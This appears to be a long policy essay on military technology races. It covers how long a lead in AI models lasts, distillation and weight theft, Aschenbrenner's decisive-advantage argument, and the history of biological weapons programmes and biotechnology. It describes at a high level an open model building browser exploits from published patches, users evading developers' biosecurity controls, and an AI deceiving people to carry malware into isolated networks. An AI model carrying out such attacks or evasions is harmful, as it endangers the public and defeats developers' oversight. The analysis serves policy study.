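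An army can get a model four months before its rival gets an equally good one and still have no lead in fielding it. For example, an army might get a model 30 days before its public release and need 180 days to field it, finishing 150 days after the release. Its rival might wait until 90 days after the release, download an equally good open-weight model and field it in 60 days, finishing on the same day. If the first army had finished fielding its model 30 days after the release, its lead would have been 120 days.

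The table adds two more invented cases. In one, the army gets the model 90 days early, the longest period in the draft of President Trump's order. In the other, the rival steals the model on the day the army gets it.

| Case | Army's access | Army's fielding time | Rival's access | Rival's fielding time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fielding | Day −30 | 180 days | Day 90 | 60 days | None |
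| Fast fielding | Day −30 | 60 days | Day 90 | 60 days | 120 days |
| Slow fielding, earlier access | Day −90 | 180 days | Day 90 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Slow fielding, theft | Day −30 | 180 days | Day −30 | 60 days | Rival leads by 120 days |

Fielding a technology a day faster helps an army as much as getting access to it a day earlier, and a slow army can save many more days by speeding up fielding than by getting earlier access.

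The fielding times are assumptions because there are no public figures for combat units on either side. The Pentagon fielded Gemini 3.1 Pro in eight weeks, but only on an unclassified website.

The formula also doesn't account for units fielding a technology at different times or for companies releasing new models. A small team of hackers could have a lead of months while the rest of its army has none. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks apart in autumn 2026, so an army that spent 180 days fielding the first would finish with an outdated model. But if both sides keep replacing their models at the same pace, the lead stays the same number of days. Its value depends on how much AI improves in that time.

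### How soon rivals get a similar model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so rivals can get its level of ability by its release date at the latest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model was released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November 2026. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

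The gap widens again until somebody releases a better open-weight model. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind.

China's army may not have had to wait for the weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already offering the model online on 23 October. By Raschka's dates, that was 52 days after a closed model had reached the same level, and the army could have asked Moonshot for a copy even earlier. But American companies may also have had private models at that level before they released one. An agency with access to those models could have a longer lead than the public dates suggest.

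Most other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Its estimate the previous October was about three months (*Open-weight models*). Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind when the test data is public, but 8 to 10 months behind when it is private. One likely reason is that developers train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. If so, private tests are a better guide to how a model would handle an army's own problems, which are not on the internet either.

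### The gap in cyber ability

Hacking is the best-measured military use of AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

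The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results are a better guide to how the models compare than to what either could do to a real target. The institute also warned that open-weight models might not match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, close to GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it six to seven months behind the closed models. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. By October, the best closed models had reached 171.

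*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, and has reason to stress the dangers of Zhipu's products. But the US Commerce Department's testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Researchers at Epoch AI gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. From these it worked out how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

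The NSA had Mythos Preview by 19 April, and a foreign agency could download GLM-5.3 by mid-September. If both agencies took equally long to start using their models, the NSA's lead was roughly five months, or somewhat more because GLM-5.3 was slightly weaker.

If a gap of that size meant the rival in the earlier example had to wait until day 195, about six and a half months, even the army that needs 180 days for fielding would have a lead of 105 days.

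### Distillation and theft

A rival can catch up faster by distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca's answers looked much like the OpenAI model's. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that such imitations copied the larger model's style much better than its knowledge.

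In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and even if the accusation is accurate, it does not show how much the exchanges improved their models.

The measured gaps already reflect any help that Chinese developers have had from distillation. If American companies got better at blocking it, the gaps might grow, though nobody knows by how much. Distillation can't begin until outsiders can query a model, so it doesn't threaten a model that a company keeps to itself.

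A model as capable as a human AI researcher would be at risk of theft. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that China could steal its weights and immediately use the copy to develop a better model. He gives no example of a state stealing a frontier model, and the public cases are less serious. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese firms. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

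Thieves also need enough chips to run what they steal. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China has plenty of computing power for a team of hackers, but it might struggle to run as many copies of a stolen model as its American owner does. This would matter most if a model's value came from having millions of copies do research.

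### Cost and reorganisation

A lead depends on how quickly armed forces adopt a technology as well as on when they get access to it. Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces field a technology long before others, and he applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He argues that two things decide who adopts a military innovation and how fast it spreads. One is money, especially the unit cost of hardware and whether civilians also buy the underlying technology. The other is how much the armed forces must reorganise, including whether the innovation changes what they see as their main job or threatens the status of their leading officers.

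Only rich countries can afford aircraft carriers, and their navies must then learn to launch and recover aircraft at sea and to coordinate the carrier with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union never managed this. By 2018 China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only beginning to get good at them. The American lead in carriers has therefore lasted for generations, even though rivals can easily see what a carrier looks like.

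Railways spread much faster because companies built them to carry goods, so no country could keep a lead in them. By the middle of the nineteenth century every country in Europe could use railways, rifles and the telegraph. Prussia was the first to combine them to move large armies quickly, and other countries then reorganised to do the same.

AI looks cheap to adopt by this standard, at least for a follower. Training a frontier model is expensive, but running one costs far less, and a government can download the weights of a slightly older model for free. Reorganisation is therefore likely to be the larger obstacle. Horowitz expected uses that threaten no one's status to spread easily. His example was Project Maven, which used software to sort drone video and did not threaten fighter pilots' jobs. He contrasted it with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could land on an aircraft carrier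 by itself. The US Navy declined to develop the X-47B into an armed aircraft and instead bought a drone to refuel crewed aircraft.

Horowitz thought a lead was most likely to last in purely military uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, because rivals might need their own breakthroughs to catch up.

The theory explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. Horowitz himself warns that it can be hard to tell whether a military's culture is open to a new technology until that military has tried to adopt it. If an AI system did part of the adapting, it could shorten the work for the follower as well as the leader.

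### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

A rival that knows exactly what it needs may still be unable to build it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. The Gillis note that Germany had a comparable battleship in service three years after Britain completed the Dreadnought in 1906. China took much longer to follow America's F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. It fielded its first stealth fighter, the J-20, about 12 years later, and the Gillis did not consider it the F-22's equal.

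The Gillis' explanation is that small faults can ruin a complex machine. Writing in War on the Rocks, they use a rate of 5.9 defects for every 1,000 lines of software. A modern fighter has millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects. An engineer can't learn how to find them all from stolen blueprints. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) concludes that China still has to go through long and expensive trial and error.

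*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a reply in The Diplomat, points out that governments restrict exports of military technology because they don't trust complexity alone to stop others from copying it. Great powers can also buy advanced weapons from each other without having to copy them, an option the Gillis discuss only briefly. China, for example, bought 24 Su-35 fighters from Russia in 2015. Two cases are also few for such a broad claim, and stealth is an extreme one, which Horowitz calls uniquely hard to copy compared with other weapons of the past few centuries.

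The Gillis' argument applies only partly to AI. A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, whereas someone who steals a drawing of a jet engine still has to learn how to build it. Complexity gives much better protection to the sensors, aircraft and communications that a weapon also needs, and to the experience of making them work together. It also protects some of the know-how for training the next model. So a rival could quickly match the American military in cyberattack, which depends mostly on the model, and still be years behind in autonomous aircraft. AI could itself speed up trial and error, as GLM-5.3 did when it worked backwards from the Firefox fixes, but engineers still have to build and fly a jet to test it.

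### Aschenbrenner's argument for a decisive advantage

None of this would matter much if a lead of a few months were worth little. Aschenbrenner thinks it could be worth everything. Of superintelligence, he writes that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." His argument in Situational Awareness has five steps:

1. A technological lead of 20 to 30 years can decide a war between large armies. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. An American-led coalition with better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.
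2. Superintelligence would speed up military research enormously. With billions of automated scientists and engineers, a country could make a century of progress in less than a decade.
3. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.
4. The advantage would extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.
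5. If AI improves itself fast enough, a lead of months could be enough, because a state could go from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI in that time. It might then disable its rival's forces by hacking, before it had built many new weapons.

The first step is weaker than the casualty figures suggest. In 1996 the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology could not explain the result without Iraq's mistakes. Iraqi units had dug poor positions and failed to post guards who could warn of an attack, which left them highly vulnerable to the coalition's weapons. A better-trained army with the same outdated tanks would probably still have lost, but it would have inflicted much heavier losses on the coalition.

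The second and third steps assume a century of progress in a decade, which is ten times the normal pace. At that speed, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but the 93-day gap that Raschka measured would equal only about two and a half years. For 93 days to become a 20-year advantage, military technology would have to advance almost 80 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner's claim about months therefore requires either much faster progress than his claim about years does, or a weapon, such as superhuman hacking, that works without decades of other advances.

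### What a decisive advantage would need

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to gain a decisive military advantage through superintelligence would defeat itself. They set out two conditions for such an advantage. First, superintelligence must produce an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military power. If its power grew gradually, other states could develop their own and keep up. They would also see the threat coming and could interfere before the leader's advantage became decisive. Second, the leader must be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

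Katzke and Futerman do not expect the same advantage from lesser forms of AI. Citing Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity, they argue that if AI spreads through the economy over many years, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, the country that develops it first may gain less than the one that uses it most widely.

The nuclear condition is very hard to meet because the attacker has to succeed almost completely. Aschenbrenner mentions Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles. If all of those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through. A government planning to attack a nuclear-armed rival would also have to trust defences it had never tested in a nuclear war, and the rival might have hidden weapons.

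A superintelligent system might find ways to locate every submarine or disable every warhead. Nobody can rule this out, and today's limits on sensors are weak evidence about what a much more capable researcher could invent. But a rival could respond without superintelligence by building more warheads, moving them more often or launching them sooner after a warning. Some of these steps would make an accidental war more likely.

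### Why a lead may buy less than it seems

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the most direct case against large first-mover gains. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the university's Perry World House, he accepts that AGI would help the country that has it but argues that war limits the rewards for being cleverer or faster than the enemy.

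Intelligence helps less in war because opponents try to be unpredictable. When each side varies its plans, even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940, the standard example of outwitting an enemy, was a gamble. French and British generals could have cut off the main attack if they had recognised it sooner. An AGI might have picked the best available gamble and still lost. Weisiger adds that early military AGI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could look for.

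He thinks AGI could most plausibly outdo people in cyberattack, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, since there is no reliable way to reach computers that have no connection to a network. That is true, but such computers can sometimes be reached. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, got into an isolated plant on portable drives, and an AI that could deceive or pay people might get them to carry in malware the same way.

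Opponents also limit the advantage of speed by adapting. In Ukraine, drones became so dangerous that both sides developed jammers and hung nets to stop them. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage also becomes the enemy's first target, so an army with AGI would have to keep replacing its drones and sensors, and its advantage would depend partly on how fast its factories could make them. Weisiger expects a wide gap between armies that use advanced AI and those that use none, but a smaller one between an army with AGI and a modern army whose AI is slightly worse.

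Winning battles may also fail to achieve the political goal. The United States had overwhelming military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the kind of government it wanted in either country. Its nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

Using a new weapon first can bring little lasting advantage, as tanks show. Britain first sent tanks into battle on the Somme in September 1916, about 18 months before Germany first used its own in March 1918. In November 1917, Britain massed hundreds of tanks at Cambrai and advanced several miles on the first day. But many of the tanks broke down or were knocked out by German guns, and within three weeks a German counterattack had retaken much of the ground.

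By 1940 both sides had plenty of tanks, and the Allies had more than Germany. Horowitz notes that the Allies also had the trucks, radios and aircraft they needed. But German commanders had worked out how to use all of these together in fast attacks, and they defeated France in six weeks without any lead in the technology. Britain had the first tanks but gained little from its lead.

The history of the tank is good evidence against assuming that the first army to field AI will win. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner, whose argument depends on AI speeding up the development of better AI. Having tanks did not help Britain's engineers design better ones any faster in 1918 than in 1916.

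### How fast AI improves

The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will speed up research so much that the leader gains decades of military technology before its rivals catch up. Weisiger says it is easier to hide nuclear weapons than to find them and easier to launch them than to defend against them. That is true now and would probably stay true through a few years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner expects progress in that time to be closer to that of the whole twentieth century, and after that much change, many present facts about war would no longer be true. Horowitz considered this possibility in 2018 and thought it unlikely that one country would get far enough ahead to secure its position before others followed.

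Recent evidence on the speed of AI progress is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute said the cyber advances of April 2026 were among the largest it had seen. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's general index. But Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own research, and none could reliably meet its standards. The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and worst at designing informative experiments, which would be a large part of an automated scientist's job.

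Even with faster research, building aircraft, interceptors and drones in large numbers would be slow, unless robots could expand factories as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects. A lead of a few months is most likely to matter in cyberattacks, which require no new factories and can be fielded quickly.

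## Biotechnology: weapons, defences and human enhancement

Armed forces have been first in some areas of biotechnology and civilians in others. Only governments have built large biological arsenals, because the weapons have no lawful buyers. Armies paid early for some important vaccines, but universities and companies led in editing genes and making DNA to order. In human enhancement, clinics already help parents choose between embryos, while armies mostly have research projects.

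### The American weapons programme

The United States began work on biological weapons in 1942, partly because it feared that Germany and Japan were ahead. George Merck, who ran one of the country's largest drug companies, led the effort, and the Army opened the programme's main laboratory at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943. Nearly 4,000 people worked for the programme at its wartime peak. Universities and companies did much of the research under contract, so the military depended on civilian scientists even though the weapons had no civilian use.

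President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, some of them to cancer research. Officials had concluded that the weapons were not militarily useful. In their study of earlier technologies, Allen and Chan attribute the policy change to the falling cost and complexity of biological weapons. A country with a huge nuclear arsenal gains little from perfecting a weapon that much poorer countries can then copy.

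Nixon was probably giving up a lead over the Soviet Union in biological weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) notes that almost every later line of Soviet research followed one already visible in the American programme. The Pentagon had made this easier by carelessly publishing technical details, which Soviet scientists apparently obtained.

### The Soviet programme after 1971

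At the end of 1971, by contrast, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union violated it from then on.

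The standard history of the Soviet biological weapons programme is a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed many of its former scientists. They put its size at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Manhattan Project employed more people at its peak, but only for a few years. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven factories were ready to start production before a major war, and together they could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year.

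Soviet officials hid their biological weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the ministries of health and agriculture. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that they classified the programme even more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Around 1970, only a few people on the military's General Staff knew about it.

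In October 1989 the director of one of the main Soviet laboratories defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close it. Party documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

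The Soviet programme drew on civilian science, most of it foreign. Soviet biology was weak because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the state had suppressed the field for decades. When American academics developed genetic engineering in the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand the biology behind it.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with close contacts in the Party leadership, saw a way to catch up. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had the most influence in winning support for the expansion. Colleagues recalled his memorandum urging the Central Committee to apply the new biology to weapons. He reportedly said that nobody in the Party would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but the government did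 issue a secret order on military biotechnology in 1971, three years before a second order covered medicine, farming and industry.

The Soviet military therefore got modern biotechnology before the rest of Soviet society, but long after American universities. An army today would be in a similar position if it adopted a commercial AI model from another country and kept its uses secret.

By 1990, after nearly two decades of large-scale work, the Soviet military had not fielded the kind of weapon that Ovchinnikov had promised. It had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them, but its stockpile contained only traditional strains, none genetically engineered, and its bombers could not have carried them to the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

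### A race with one runner

Many people in the Soviet programme believed they were racing the United States. Zilinskas reports that all the scientists from the secret laboratories whom he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings, where officers told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was crude propaganda.

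American openness did little to change this. Reporters watched the disposal of the American weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to the former weapons laboratories, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could always suppose that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and drug companies, which a tour of the old laboratories could not disprove.

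American disinformation also supported the Soviet suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret weapons programme was continuing. The White House's National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

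In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and suggested that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also thought it might have caused a large expansion of Soviet anthrax production (Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012)). But Leitenberg concluded in 2014, from his interviews with former officials, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He also noted that Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American programme.

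These judgements are mostly compatible. A false belief could have led officials to make more of one weapon and helped keep the scientists working, without causing the decision to expand. The belief certainly didn't start the programme, which began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one.

The belief that the Americans had a secret programme also suited people who wanted money for the Soviet one. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but they would not necessarily have told anyone lower down. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get funding. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, had colleagues who thought them pointless in a country with so many nuclear missiles. A secret American programme would have been his best argument against them, and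 hardly anyone had both the clearance and the information to contradict him.

The Soviet Union and the United States were not racing in biological weapons after 1969, because the United States had stopped its programme while the Soviet Union accelerated its own. The treaty could have helped each side see what the other was doing, but American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site inspections that Britain proposed in its draft. The Americans did not learn the scale of the Soviet programme until the defection, and Soviet planners had no trusted way to confirm that the Americans had stopped. Supporters of the Soviet programme could therefore justify it with a suspected American programme as easily as with a real one, and the suspicion was hard to disprove.

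### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups, access to the open scientific literature, and several members with scientific training, including one who had studied virology at graduate level. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to make and spread biological weapons in and around Tokyo, but it did not kill anyone with them.

Aum was much more successful with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues later interviewed senior members in prison. They judged the biological programme a failure and the chemical one more capable than the subway attack suggested.

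Aum learned from published work what was possible but lacked the ability to do it. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practising beside someone who already has it. A secret group can't easily hire such a person or ask outsiders why an experiment has failed. The Soviet state, unlike Aum, could build an arsenal from traditional strains because it had experienced staff, test sites and decades to work. But Aum was only one group, and an unusually badly run one, so its failure doesn't prove that others would fail.

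### AI and laboratory skill

An AI model could supply some of the advice that Aum lacked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). Experts using the internet had also worked on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from the models.

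Laboratory experiments gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the whole series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps.

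Together these results suggest that AI helped novices much more with knowledge than with practical laboratory work. But the laboratory trial used models from the middle of 2025, and today's are far more capable. The trial is also a poor guide to how much AI would help a state laboratory, whose staff already have the practical skills and might gain more from better designs. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a virus unlike any in nature (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

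States do seem interested. Bettelheim and Owens describe five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more capable in order to study them. Anthropic concluded that governments it worries about have ties to large research efforts that could serve good or harmful ends, and that they regularly get around its controls. It did not take these cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

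That is weak evidence of weapons work, because a government preparing defences would ask many of the same questions. Anthropic itself said it is hard to tell what a sophisticated user intends. Soviet officials treated ordinary American research as proof of a hidden weapons programme, and suspicious questions put to a chatbot could mislead a government in the same way.

### Who gets the restricted models

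OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April 2026 and restricted access to it. On 29 May it opened the model to selected American government agencies and allied partners with public health and biodefence missions, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026). Outside developers building tools to prepare for pandemics can also apply, and OpenAI pays for their access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. OpenAI says in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it aims for frontier AI to "meaningfully advantage" defenders.

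A military laboratory working on vaccines could fit that description, but so could a civilian health agency or a start-up. OpenAI briefed the White House on its plans but chose the partners itself. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate scheme that lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's main models for biology. The Pentagon gets no priority access for biology, and President Trump's executive order on early access does not change this because it covers only models that are exceptionally good at hacking.

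Developers have mostly tested the biological risks of the AI models they release to everyone. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that trusted-access programmes get less consistent attention, even though they let people use abilities that developers withhold from the public.

Smaller AI models trained mostly on biological data are much easier to get. Developers usually publish their weights, as Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). An army, a drug company and a student can therefore get most of these models on the same day, and any advantage after that comes from their laboratories and staff. The institute tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes such models safer. It found the method effective, but further training could undo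 some of the protection.

### Vaccines and gene editing

Armies have good reason to pay for medicine. Disease caused more Russian casualties than weapons did in each of Russia's three big wars between 1904 and 1921, according to Zilinskas. The US Army sponsored the first widely used influenza vaccine and gave it to soldiers in 1945, a year before civilians could get it. The Pentagon gave anthrax vaccine to about 150,000 service members during the Gulf War of 1990–91 and began a routine, compulsory programme in 1998. Few civilians wanted that vaccine, so soldiers were by far the largest group to receive it.

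A military can fund a technology early without being the first to work on it, as happened with mRNA vaccines. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania published the crucial discovery in 2005. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began backing the technology several years later, and in 2013 it awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, a three-year-old company with no product on the market. The agency wanted a quick way to protect troops from a previously unknown disease.

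Britain gave the first dose of an authorised mRNA vaccine to a 90-year-old civilian in December 2020. American soldiers and hospital workers began getting theirs the following week. DARPA's support probably sped up the technology's development, though DARPA was one of several funders and far more money came during the pandemic. DARPA's support did not give the armed forces a lead over civilians, and seeking one would have been foolish because soldiers catch diseases from the people around them.

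A vaccine that a military kept secret could look to rivals like preparation for war, because a state planning to attack with a disease would want to protect its own troops first. Open defences are less alarming and might also discourage an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strategy that combines prevention with detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them and recovering quickly.

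Civilians led more clearly in gene editing. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published the CRISPR method, a cheap and precise way to cut DNA. DARPA responded in 2017 with Safe Genes, a $65 million programme to control or reverse gene editing. Two companies developed the first approved CRISPR medicine, a treatment for two inherited blood disorders, which Britain approved in November 2023. Companies also dominate DNA synthesis, which means making DNA to order, because researchers and drug firms buy far more synthetic DNA than any army does.

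The Pentagon struggles to buy from biotechnology companies. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, explains that companies won't build large factories for products such as rocket propellant made by microbes unless the Pentagon tells them what it will buy. Military specifications often assume older ways of making things, so a biological product can fail to qualify even if it works. In 2024 the Pentagon began funding plans for such factories, awarding 34 companies more than $60 million in total. In June 2026 the US Army sought organisations to run a biotechnology accelerator, worth up to $95 million, for defences against biological and similar weapons, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches $95 million biotech accelerator* (2026).

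### The commission's warning about China

The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) published its report in April 2025 after two years of study. It concluded that the United States was falling behind China, which had treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years, in important areas and had about three years to respond. The commission recommended that the US government spend at least $15 billion over five years to attract more private investment.

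The commission was most convincing about drug supplies. It cited a 2024 industry survey in which 79% of American drug companies depended on Chinese firms for at least part of their manufacturing. It imagined a crisis over Taiwan in which China cuts off a cancer drug and Americans demand that their government give way. Cutting off supplies would give China real leverage without its army having to use any biotechnology.

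NSCEB had much less support for its claim that the United States could never catch up if China was first to a "ChatGPT moment" in biotechnology. Its main comparison was with the aeroplane, which the United States invented. The country had fallen behind in military aviation by the First World War but later dominated it. That history suggests that a country with enough industry can recover from a late start. The commission named no breakthrough in biotechnology that would stop a follower from learning the same thing.

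Much of what followed was aimed at Chinese companies. On 18 December 2025 Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal agencies from contracting with "biotechnology companies of concern" (Goodwin, *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions and New Opportunities*, 2025). In June 2026 the Pentagon included Chinese biotechnology firms in its list of Chinese military companies, which NSCEB (2026) welcomed. On 22 October the US Treasury issued a rule on American investment abroad that covers biotechnology, and NSCEB said the rule followed one of its recommendations.

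Congress has also tried to speed up American work. By NSCEB's count, 26 provisions that at least partly reflected the commission's recommendations had become law by 1 May 2026. In June the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with more, including trials of small factories that could make biological products near the front and of systems that look for unknown pathogens on military bases. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) lists more than a dozen such measures. Most are pilots, briefings and reports, so units may not see any difference for years.

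Other government decisions went in the opposite direction. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* points out that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research grants to leading universities and pushed out a quarter of the staff at the agency that approves drugs. These decisions suggest that losing a race in biotechnology was not the government's main worry.

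In June 2026 NSCEB published an analysis that claimed China was using the strategies in the commission's own plan, in areas from regulation to data, and said this made action more urgent. But the commission had already written that China made biotechnology a priority two decades earlier. The similarity is evidence of a race only if Chinese officials were reacting to the American plan, and they may simply have been continuing policies that any government would use to build up an industry.

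### Embryo selection

Human enhancement could in principle make a country's whole population more capable, not only its soldiers. The most discussed method is embryo selection. In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and transfer one to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can test the embryos' DNA and predict which child would score highest on some trait.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains in intelligence in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). By their estimate, choosing the best of ten embryos would add up to 11.5 IQ points on average. The calculation goes like this:

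1. IQ scores have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, of 15 points.
2. Suppose that half of the variation comes from genes whose effects simply add up. About half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings, so the standard deviation among embryos from the same parents is 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points.
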